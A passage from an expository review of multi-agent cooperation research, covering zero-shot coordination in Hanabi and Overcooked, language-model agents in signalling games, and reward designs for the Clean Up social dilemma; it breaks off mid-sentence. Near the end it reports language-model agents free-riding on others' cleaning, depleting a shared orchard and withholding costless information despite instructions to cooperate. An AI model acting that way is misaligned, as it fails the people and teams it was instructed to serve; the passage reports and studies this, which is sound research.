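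| One player picks | The stranger picks | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Any lever at random | Any lever at random | (9 · 1.0 + 0.9) / 100 = 0.099 |
| One of the nine | One of the nine at random | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| The 0.9 lever | One of the nine | 0 |
| The 0.9 lever | The 0.9 lever | 0.9 |

The 0.9 lever is a good choice even for a player who is far from sure that the stranger will pick it too. Let q be the probability that the stranger picks it, and suppose the stranger otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. The expected payoff is then 0.9q for the 0.9 lever and (1 − q)/9 for any other lever. These are equal when q is about 0.11, so the 0.9 lever is better whenever q is higher.

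In self-play, an agent's partner is a copy of itself, so it can earn 1.0 every time by always picking the same one of the nine levers that pay 1.0. The 0.9 lever, which is the right choice with an unfamiliar partner, is therefore the only lever it will never settle on. Across 30 training runs, self-play agents earned 1.0 with themselves but failed when paired with agents from other runs.

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return, J(π₁, π₂). Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes the partner:

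π* = the policy that maximises E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn at random from Φ

Φ is the set of the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a way of relabelling the situations, observations and actions that leaves the game as it was, so that for every situation s and action a,

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

and the rewards and observations match in the same way. In effect, the agent practises with a partner that follows the same policy but may have different names for everything. In the lever game, swapping any of the nine equal levers changes nothing. If the agent always picks one of them, its relabelled partner picks each of the nine equally often, and the pair averages 1/9. No symmetry can move the 0.9 lever, because its payoff is different, so a pair that picks it earns 0.9 under every relabelling.

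Other-Play assumes that designers who can't discuss a particular game can still agree on how to train their agents. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses it, the other can't do better than to use it too. But in the lever game, an Other-Play agent paired with an ordinary self-play agent scores nothing.

### From levers to Hanabi

*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 5! = 120 symmetries in Hanabi, one for each way of rearranging its five colours. During Other-Play training, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player, so a card that looks blue to one may look red to the other. A hint that picks out the playable cards still works, because each player's shuffle recolours the cards and the stacks on the table in the same way. Shuffling does break private codes like the one Carroll and colleagues mention, in which agents had learned to hint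 "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, because the partner would see a different colour each time.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD (Simplified Action Decoder), the leading reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi at the time. They also tried an auxiliary loss that trained the network to predict whether a card was playable, safe to discard or unknown. They trained 12 agents of each kind, using four network designs with three random starting points each, and had each pair play 10,000 games.

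| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary loss | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost no guide to how well an agent plays with a stranger. Other-Play raised the cross-play score sixfold and lowered the self-play score by only 0.04. The auxiliary loss alone helped even more, probably because it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards. Some codes still work when the colours are shuffled, because they don't depend on which colour is named. One Other-Play agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card".

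Twenty members of a board game club, none of them experts, then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. Two people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. Both averages would be lower under the usual scoring in Hanabi research, because Hu and colleagues let players keep their points after losing all their lives instead of counting the game as 0.

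The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, much higher than its 9.15 with people. Scoring well with such similar agents is therefore weak evidence that an agent will coordinate well with people.

Other-Play also has to be given the symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. They avoid the problem by training a series of agents at successive levels, each of which learns the best response to the one below. Hu and colleagues had tried this and never got above 2.5 points in cross-play. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got results competitive with the best methods. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) instead learn the symmetries, including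 transformations that preserve the expected score but aren't exact relabellings. Agents trained this way averaged 23.59 points with transformed versions of their partners.

### Overcooked with people

Carroll and colleagues trained agents for five kitchens. Some learned by self-play, some trained together in a population of three, and some practised with a model trained to imitate people. The model learned from about 16 recorded games between people in each kitchen. Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent.

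The agents that had practised with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the other two kinds. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The effect was weaker than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around a stubborn partner. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, many of them with people who seemed to be getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. When they included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant.

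In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if traffic only went one way, and kept bumping into their human partner until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and stood waiting for its soup even if the person had started filling the bottom pot. The agents trained with the human model used both pots and sometimes followed the person's route.

Recording people for every new task is slow. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a varied crowd of artificial partners, in a version of the game with tomato soup. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

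1. Train 32 self-play agents separately, so that they settle on different conventions. Save each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to score as well as possible with all of them.

The frozen partners can't adjust to the new agent, so it has to adjust to them. The half-trained and untrained ones prepare it for partners who are slow or clumsy. They turned out to matter a great deal, as the average number of soups served with unfamiliar partners shows:

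| Test partner | All 96 partners | Fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a person | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

With the model of a person as test partner, adding variety to the pool helped little beyond 32 self-play agents. The average rose from 8.4 soups for a pool of four to 10.6 for 32 and 10.8 for 128. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool.

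They then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of partners, paying them ten cents for each soup served. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent served significantly more soups than any others, including teams with an agent trained on a human model. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though only narrowly over the agent trained on the human model. That model was built from five recorded games per kitchen, fewer than Carroll and colleagues had used, so better recordings might have narrowed the gap. One participant said some partners stepped around people, while others stayed blocked until the person made room.

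In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) trained an agent on conventions designed to differ from one another. In the Overcooked layout Coordination Ring, their agent was the only one tested to beat 3.25, the average score of people playing with an expert human partner.

All the partners in such a pool still pursue the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, and a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had never trained with a partner like that, and it added onions to the person's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. The paper's remedy is to include partners with odd preferences in the pool. The agent then faces part of the same problem as the Minecraft assistant, which had to find out what the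 person wanted.

### One partner and a hundred quadrillion kitchens

Another approach, which Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019, is to train a single agent on many different kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). They trained their agents only in self-play, the method that had failed before, but in kitchens from a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. The generator starts with the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, scatters pots, onions, dishes and serving points, and sometimes rotates the room by 90 degrees. It rejects any layout that matches one of the original five.

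Jha and colleagues first tried the idea in a small game much like the one with two drones, where two agents had to go to different green squares. Single-task self-play agents failed with partners from other training runs. Agents trained on shuffled positions scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in a layout they had never seen, where a perfect responder would get 0.955. When the researchers added a second pair of squares that gave the same reward, the score fell to 0.404, still above Fictitious Co-Play's 0.251. The drop suggests that training in varied rooms helps less when agents must choose among several good solutions.

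In Overcooked, every method had three billion steps of training. Agents trained in one kitchen, including Fictitious Co-Play agents, scored zero in each of 100 new kitchens. They had learned something like "go to the third square from the left and interact". Agents trained across many kitchens could cook in the new ones with new partners. They also did better in cross-play in the five standard kitchens, even though only the single-kitchen agents had trained there. Varying the kitchen probably helps with unfamiliar partners because a habit such as always using the top pot is of little use when the pots are in different places in each kitchen, so the agent has to attend to the objects and to its partner.

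Eighty people then played with the agents in the two hardest standard kitchens, 40 in each. The agents trained across kitchens scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had trained in those same kitchens. E3T makes the practice partner partly random and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions. People nevertheless rated the agents trained across kitchens as more adaptable, more enjoyable and less frustrating, and collided with them least. Jha and colleagues think that these agents sometimes lost points by adapting to a person's poor strategy. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the score matters compared with the person's experience of working with the agent.

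Adding more variety to training did not always help. Adding E3T's random partner to the varied kitchens cut the cross-play score in the standard kitchens from about 131 to 28, apparently because the agents needed larger networks or more training to cope with both. When Jha and colleagues gave an agent extra practice in one kitchen, it improved there but got worse in new ones.

### Language-model agents, a cat and a dog

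All these agents began training with no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human text and can play a game from a written description without practice. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether this makes language models better at working with unfamiliar partners.

The researchers tested two kinds of agent. A *text agent* reads the rules, its role and what has happened so far, and chooses one action at a time. A *code agent* reads only the rules and writes a program that can play both roles. The researchers then paired one role from one agent's program with the other role from another agent's program. They told both kinds of agent to expect independently developed partners and to aim for a high score with them.

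In the game they studied most closely, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light that Bob can see, or leave it off, at no charge. She can also remove the wall, which subtracts 5, or end the game for 1 point. Bob gets 10 for a correct guess, −10 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining to guess. Let m be the probability that Alice and Bob read the light in the same way. If Bob trusts the light, the expected values are

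signal with the light: 10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10

remove the wall: 10 − 5 = 5

Signalling is better than removing the wall only if m is above 0.75. For two strangers with no convention, m is 0.5 and the signal is worth nothing on average, so Alice should remove the wall, which, like choosing the 0.9 lever, doesn't require a convention.

Most of the leading models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro always used "light on" for the cat, which worked perfectly with a copy of itself but badly with other models. In one game it did so even after reasoning that the choice was arbitrary. Its partner, GPT-5.2, decided that a light was naturally a warning and guessed dog. Even pairs of the same model often failed. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75, and two of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50. When told that its partner was a copy of itself, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 per cent of games instead of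 75 per cent, although its copies had no consistent code to rely on.

Stronger models were not reliably better. Qwen3-14B, a small model, found the safe strategy, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, did not. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the main tests, but the few that Hayler and colleagues added also gave mixed results. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

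### When the words help

Changing the names of things in a game changed what the models did, even though names don't affect the payoffs. GPT models removed the wall more often when the light was red or blue instead of on or off. Translating the rules into German also changed several models' choices. Code agents relied heavily on alphabetical order but didn't agree on how to apply it. Cat comes before dog, and some agents matched the cat with "on", while others read off and on as 0 and 1 and matched the cat with "off". The order of the animals is reversed in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

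Two players can sometimes coordinate because a label suggests the same choice to both. In one card game, either of two equally good conventions was worth 10 points, and a safe choice was worth 8. Code agents from different models almost always matched A with 1 and C with 2, and so earned 10. An agent that can't use the labels has to take the 8. In another game, one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate a card in their partner's. Text agents did about as well as people, even when the natural hint had no feature in common with the right card. Code agents did poorly because they sorted the cards by name or position.

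The same habit is harmful when the names and the payoffs favor different answers. In the original version of the first card game, only one code earns the full 10 points, and it matches A with 2. Alphabetical order gave the code agents a second, lower-scoring code to choose from, and their cross-play scores fell. Hayler and colleagues also built a new lever game in which one lever has a slightly higher payoff, 1.01, and a big red arrow marks a different lever. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either rule would have worked if both models' programs had followed it.

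### A shared definition

Other-Play relies on designers agreeing on how to train their agents. Hayler and colleagues propose a counterpart for language models called the coordination-friendly definition (CFD), a short text that every developer would put in their agent's instructions. Under their handwritten version, the agent should check whether its signal could be swapped for an equivalent one, or whether two similar players could trade roles. If so, the plan depends on an arbitrary convention, and the agent should avoid that plan.

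With this text, both Grok and GPT-5.2 removed the wall and scored 5.00 with no failures. Grok's text agents failed less often in six of the nine games, and GPT-5.2's did in five. Code agents gained little outside the cat-and-dog game and the game with the arrow.

The definition can also make agents too cautious. Hayler and colleagues tested a ten-round version of the signalling game, in which players can establish a code early and then use it. Without the definition, pairs of Grok agents averaged 95.8 points and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents 82.7. With it, both kinds averaged 50, because they took the safe 5 points in every round. In another game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. Any decision about who goes first is arbitrary, so agents with the definition sometimes waited for each other indefinitely, as two identical Waymo cars once did at a narrow passage.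 Grok's failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent, but its average score improved from about −150 to −16, because waiting loses far fewer points than a collapse.

The researchers then had a language model write and revise definitions, and kept those that raised the scores of Grok's code agents in two of the games. The final definition is about a third as long as the handwritten one. It tells the agent to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations the partner might plausibly have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It helped Grok's text agents more than the handwritten version did, and brought modest gains when programs written by different models played together.

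### Conventions from human text

People often coordinate without talking because they share a background. Hu and colleagues mention the classic example of two friends who have lost each other in New York and have to guess where to meet. A famous landmark is a better choice than a random street corner. Agents trained only by reinforcement learning lack this kind of shared background. Language models get a lot of it from their training text, and the card games show that two different models can sometimes use it to settle on the same choice.

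But human text contains many conventions, and an agent can't learn from it which one its partner is using. A light can mean a warning or the first item on a list. In a small version of Hanabi, a common failure involved the "Good Touch Principle", by which players give hints only about cards that will eventually be played. The model receiving the hint interpreted it by this principle, but the model giving it had not followed the principle, which made things worse than if they had used no convention.

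Scores in full Hanabi support the same conclusion. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Mahesh Ramesh and others in which the strongest language-model agents averaged about 15 points. These agents had help from a program that worked out what the hints implied, and they did not receive the usual score of zero for losing all their lives. Experienced people score above 20, and the best zero-shot methods above 24. The last figure slightly overstates how well reinforcement learning agents work with unfamiliar partners, since they are playing with others trained by the same method. Hu and colleagues' agent also scored only about 15 with people. Still, the benchmark's cross-play scores improved with stronger models, while results in the cat-and-dog game did not improve consistently.

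Pretraining seems to give language models part of what the earlier agents lacked, a stock of possible conventions, and in repeated games the models can settle on one quickly. At a first meeting they also need to judge how likely the partner is to choose the same convention, and the models in these tests were often far too confident that it would. Hayler and colleagues caution that their tests can't show whether these failures came from poor reasoning about the partner or from not noticing that no convention exists.

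## Dividing unequal work in the Clean Up game

Players in Hanabi and Overcooked share a reward, so none of them loses by doing the duller job. In Clean Up, five agents share a map with an orchard and a river, and each agent earns 1 for every apple it picks. Waste builds up in the river, and apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean it. Cleaning earns nothing, so an agent can free-ride by picking apples while others clean.

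### Why independent learners stop cleaning

The orchard and the river are far enough apart that nobody can pick and clean at the same time. In the version that McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, used to train agents, the chance that an apple grows back is

0.03 · (0.32 − w) / 0.32

where w is the share of the river that waste covers. A clean river gives a chance of 3 per cent. If waste covers 16 per cent of the river, the chance is half that, and from 32 per cent upwards nothing grows.

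McKee and colleagues also had 120 people play the game in groups of five. In each round, they sorted the players into those who did a substantial amount of cleaning and those who did little or none. These are the average numbers of apples a player picked:

| | The other four clean | The other four don't clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cleans** | 372 | 150 |
| **Player doesn't clean** | 466 | 110 |

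A player whose companions all clean gains 94 apples by leaving the work to them. But if all five leave the cleaning to others, each ends up with 110 apples instead of 372. (They get any apples at all because the rounds played by people began with a clean river.) The game differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma in that, if nobody else is cleaning, a player does better by cleaning than by joining the others in the orchard. The player would do better still if someone else cleaned instead.

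Agents that learn by trial and error can also learn to clean too little. Suppose a spell of cleaning means giving up three apples now and makes ten more grow later, which the five agents share equally. The group gains seven apples, but the cleaner gives up three and gets only two back. If those two arrive 50 steps later and the discount factor is 0.99, they count for only 2 · 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 1.2. All five agents therefore learn to clean less, so the river fills with waste and the apples stop growing.

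### A penalty for unequal rewards

One remedy is to make agents averse to inequality. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula from behavioural economics and adapted it to games that unfold over time. Agent i receives

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is its reward from the game, N is the number of agents, and e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count for progressively less. The sums run over the other agents. The α term penalizes the agent for having less than others, and the β term penalizes it for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt.

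Suppose three agents in the orchard each have a running total of 10, while the two at the river have 0. With β = 0.05 and no envy, each picker loses

0.05/4 · (10 + 10) = 0.25

on every step. A picker that finds one apple every four steps then gains nothing from it. Cleaning reduces the penalty, because it produces apples for the others to eat.

In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently did most of the cleaning, and the group earned far more than ordinary learners did. Guilt seems to work mainly by making a distant consequence immediate, since its benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty.

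Envy did not help in Clean Up. It gives agents a reason to use a beam that fines others 50 points, but fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Envy worked better in a companion game called Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave some nearby apples unpicked. There, a single envious agent could keep the others from taking too many apples, although the fines cancelled out much of what the group gained.

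The weakness of guilt is that it needs company. Hughes and colleagues show this with a simplified calculation. Let c and d be the short-term payoffs of a cleaner and a free-rider, with d larger, and suppose x of the N agents clean. The average payoff is d − (d − c) · x/N. If a free-rider loses w times the amount by which it exceeds the average, it is left with

d − w · (d − c) · x/N

This is less than c only if x is greater than N/w. With five agents and w = 2, free-riding is worthwhile until there are at least three cleaners. Agents without guilt can also exploit those with it, so most of the group must have it.

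The designers wrote a concern for other agents' rewards into each agent's own reward, so every agent has to be able to see what the others receive. The formula has no term for cleaning, and the agents had to discover that cleaning would reduce the inequality.

### A bonus for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried a reward that doesn't mention fairness or other agents' results. Agent k gets a bonus, added to its reward for apples, whenever its action changes what others do:

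influence = Σ D( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ), summed over the other agents j

The first p gives the probabilities of agent j's next actions, given what k has just done and what j observes (sⱼ). The second gives j's probabilities averaged over everything k might have done instead. D measures how far apart the two are.

For example, suppose B heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if A moves and 0.1 if A stands still, and A moves half the time. Averaged over A's choices, B's probability is 0.5. When A moves, its influence is

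0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

If B took no account of A, the influence would be zero.

In one of the successful runs, the agent with the influence bonus moved only when it was going for an apple and otherwise stood still. An agent cleaning the river could not see the orchard, but it could tell from the first agent's movements whether apples had grown. The first agent therefore acted as a lookout, and the agents did not take turns cleaning.

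Jaques and colleagues tested three versions. The first reads the other agents' policies directly during training. The second rewards influence through messages. In the third, each agent learns to predict the others' actions and estimates its influence from those predictions. The table gives the group's total reward in both games:

| Agents | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
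| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, reading others' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, predicting others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat ordinary learners in both games, but none beat inequity-averse learners in both. The third scored highest in Clean Up and is the most realistic, since an agent only has to watch what others do.

Of all the changes to the reward, the influence bonus is the least directly tied to cooperation, which is also its main risk. In a simple test, one agent could release another from a box. Ordinary learners never did so, while agents with the influence bonus did in 88 per cent of runs. Opening the box greatly changes what the other agent does, but shutting that agent in would also have a large effect. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to gain influence without cooperating. They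 expect this to happen less when agents influence each other through messages, because listeners train only on their own game rewards and can ignore a message that doesn't help them.

### Reputation and taking turns

People usually care what others think of their contribution. McKee and colleagues gave their agents a version of this motive by adding a second term to the reward for apples:

−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

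Here c is how much the agent has recently cleaned, and c̄ is the group's average. On average α was about 2.7 and β about 0.18, so cleaning less than the group's average was about 15 times as bad as cleaning more than it by the same amount.

The researchers then compared two conditions. In the identifiable condition, people saw each player in a different colour, with a bar showing how much each had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same, and each person saw only their own bar. The agents kept the same reward in both conditions, but in the anonymous one they received information only about cleaning by agents within nine squares.

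| | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's score | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Separate territories (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

People and agents played with different settings, so only the changes within each pair of columns are comparable. When others could identify them, both groups cleaned more, scored higher, took turns more and divided the river into territories less.

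The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five go in strict rotation. It is worth working out what chance would give. If each player were equally likely to make the next trip, the score would average

1 − (0.2 · 1 + 0.16 · 0.75 + 0.128 · 0.5 + 0.1024 · 0.25) ≈ 0.59

where each product is the probability that a player's last trip was none, one, two or three trips ago, times the deduction for going again so soon. The agents' 0.75 is clearly a rotation. The people's 0.62 is hardly more regular than a random order, although the rise from 0.58 was statistically significant and groups that took turns more did earn more. "People shared the trips more evenly" would be a safer description than "people took turns".

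In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a later account of the same experiment, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggest that the agents took turns rather than dividing the river into territories because turns are easier to discover. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarcer unless someone else goes to the river, which gives the agents a reliable cue to learn from. To discover territories, five agents moving at random would each have to stay in a separate patch of river long enough to benefit, which is very unlikely.

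This remedy comes closest to writing cooperation into the reward, because the formula counts cleaning directly. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation, since it assumes that all the agents already know they should clean. Still, the added term is never positive, and it is zero if nobody cleans. By the end of training it was small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues think it nudges the group to clean enough to discover that cleaning leads to apples. The formula has no term for taking turns, so the agents learned the rotation themselves.

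The identifiable condition let players both recognise each other and see how much each one had cleaned, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't show that keeping track of reputations is enough to produce cooperation. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a reputation system alone did not lead learning agents to cooperate, but it did when combined with added rewards.

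### One reward for the whole team

A team reward would remove the dilemma, because an apple would then be worth the same to an agent no matter who picks it. But it would also bring back the lazy agent problem. Hughes and colleagues warned in 2018 that this problem grows with the number of agents.

Jaques and colleagues tested something close to a team reward by giving each agent its own reward plus a fraction of everyone else's. The best fraction was 0.85. The groups earned more than ordinary learners, but their earnings were split very unequally. In every Clean Up run with a total above 20, at least one agent picked no apples. The individual scores don't show whether such an agent was cleaning full-time or doing nothing.

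*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) shows more clearly which agents did what, in a version of the game with four agents. Two started near the orchard and two near the waste. When the researchers trained them on a team reward, one that started near the orchard took over the apple picking, and one that started near the waste mostly cleaned. A team reward can therefore produce stable roles. It may also cause self-sacrifice, because an agent loses nothing by having no apples of its own.

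Training can also encourage agents to develop different roles. Teams often use one network for all their agents, so that each benefits from what the others learn, but this makes it harder for them to specialise. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, kept the shared learning and gave each agent a role, which is a short list of numbers. On every step, the method works like this:

1. A shared network takes in what an agent observes and produces a range of likely roles, from which the program draws one.
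2. A second shared network turns the role into the weights of the agent's own small network, which estimates Q for each possible action.
3. During training only, a mixing network combines the agents' Q estimates into one for the whole team, so that the team reward can train all of them.

Nothing so far makes the roles useful, so Wang and colleagues added two auxiliary losses:

total loss = L_TD + λ₁ · L_identifiable + λ₂ · L_specialised

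L_TD is the usual error in the Q estimates, here the team's, and the λs are weights. The second term is small if an agent's role fits its behaviour over a longer period, which stops roles from changing at random from one step to the next. The third term compares every pair of agents, i and j. It pushes the sum

(how well j's behaviour predicts i's role) + (how different their behaviour is)

up to at least 1, with both parts on a scale from 0 to 1, while keeping the measured differences as small as possible overall. Suppose j's behaviour predicts i's role with a score of 0.9. Then a difference of 0.1 is enough. If it predicts the role with a score of only 0.2, the two have to behave very differently. Agents therefore end up either sharing a role or doing distinct jobs.

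ROMA beat earlier methods in simulated battles from the video game StarCraft II. In one battle, the roles depended at first on where the units stood, later on how much health they had left, and finally on both. The healthiest unit moved towards the enemy and drew fire away from injured ones. The roles were specialised, but a unit's role changed with its condition. The designers built in a preference for distinct roles but left the agents to learn what those roles should be. Because all the agents shared the reward, none needed an incentive to accept the dangerous job.

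### Agents that expect others to learn

Selfish agents may also learn to cooperate without any change to their rewards if they are "learning-aware", meaning they take into account that others learn from what they do. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) first trained such agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1.

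The learning-aware agent plays a series of games against a naive learner, one that changes its policy after each game to raise its own reward. The agent remembers the whole series, and its training counts the reward from all of it. There is one complication. The naive learner plays B games in parallel and learns from them together, so an action in any of them can affect all B games in the next round. The method, COALA-PG, therefore replaces the reward Rₜ in the policy-gradient formula from the GoalCycle section with

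(1/B) · [reward in the rest of this game + reward in all later games, summed over all B]

Suppose the agent plays four parallel games with the learner. Defecting now earns the agent an extra 1 in one game, but it makes the learner less cooperative, so the agent later earns 0.5 less in each of the four. A method that counts only the rewards from that one game calculates 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and makes defection more likely. COALA-PG averages over all four games, which gives ¼ · (1 − 4 · 0.5) = −0.25, so it makes defection less likely.

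What the agent learns from this is at first not cooperation but extortion. Imagine that A cooperates 60 per cent of the time after B has cooperated, and never after B has defected. If B always defects, it soon earns nothing. If B always cooperates, it averages

0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · (−1) = 0.2

while A averages 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 2 = 1.4. A learner in B's position gradually accepts the bad deal, because it is better than nothing.

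When two agents that have learned extortion meet, each one's strategy makes it worthwhile for the other to cooperate more, and training turns both into cooperators. But a group made up only of learning-aware agents stays in mutual defection, because they need naive learners to learn from that their own behaviour can change a partner's. Meulemans and colleagues found robust cooperation when they trained a mixture of naive and learning-aware agents.

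The next experiments used CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of the game in which agents can also freeze each other for a while. Learning-aware agents that had trained in a mixed group earned more with each other than agents trained by earlier methods did. They also divided the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less. When paired with a naive learner, they left most of the cleaning to it, though it still earned more than it did with agents trained by the earlier methods. The learning-aware agents had therefore learned to share the work with partners they could not get to do more than their part, not to avoid free-riding in general. These results may not extend to five players, where one agent's behaviour has less effect on what each of the others learns.

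A follow-up paper, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), makes the method much simpler by removing the special learning rule and the separate group of naive learners. Its agents spent half their games with another learning agent and half with partners that followed a fixed, randomly chosen strategy. Each game had 100 rounds, and nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had. To do well, an agent had to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it, without any change to its network. Because they adapted, the agents were open to extortion, as the naive learners had been, and they again moved from extortion to cooperation.

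Two comparisons support this explanation. Agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only with other learners, and also when they received a description of their partner at the start of each game and so didn't need to infer anything. In the Overcooked experiments, varied partners made an agent better at fitting in with strangers. Here they also changed whether cooperating was worthwhile. Weis and colleagues think the result could carry over to language models, which already train on very varied material and adapt to what they read, but their experiments used only small networks and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

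### Language models at the river

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put current language models into a harder version of Clean Up without training them for it. Agents have to find out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Five copies of a model play five rounds on the same map. They can't talk to each other, and each sees only its own score but can keep notes from one round to the next.

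To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues used the effective number of cleaners:

1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the work. If all five do the same amount, the result is 5. If one does 60 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, it is 1 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5.

The number fell from round to round for every model except the small Qwen3.5-4B, probably because that model was slow to learn how the tools worked. In teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4, the total amount of cleaning stayed high, so the agents were specialising. The fall looked more like free-riding in teams of GPT-6-Sol and three other models, which cleaned less in later rounds and earned less. After a good round, one agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Since the agents saw only their own apples, they could easily credit a good score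 to their picking and overlook the cleaning that had made it possible. Ordinary reinforcement learners make the same mistake, though these agents made it in written notes and over a few rounds.

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. Claude kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The team picked more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. With only three runs, the exact ranking is uncertain. In a similar version of Harvest, Claude had nothing to gain by holding back, because the other four ate whatever it left. It soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the team used up the orchard as fast as the less restrained models did on their own.

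## When language-model agents withhold free help or give unwanted help

In Clean Up, an agent gives up apples to clean the river. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game in which agents lose nothing by helping, and all have instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. Several language models still withheld information that the others needed. Agents can also give unwanted help, by doing favours that bypass an agreed procedure and damage somebody else's work.

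### Sharing that costs nothing

Ten copies of a model play employees of an imaginary company for 20 rounds. At the start, they hold 100 different pieces of information between them, such as a department's budget or a region's sales figures. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request and send any number of pieces, and submit any task for which it has all four. A submitted task earns the agent $10,000, and a new task takes its place.

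An agent that sends a piece also keeps it. If Rᵢ is the revenue of agent i, then

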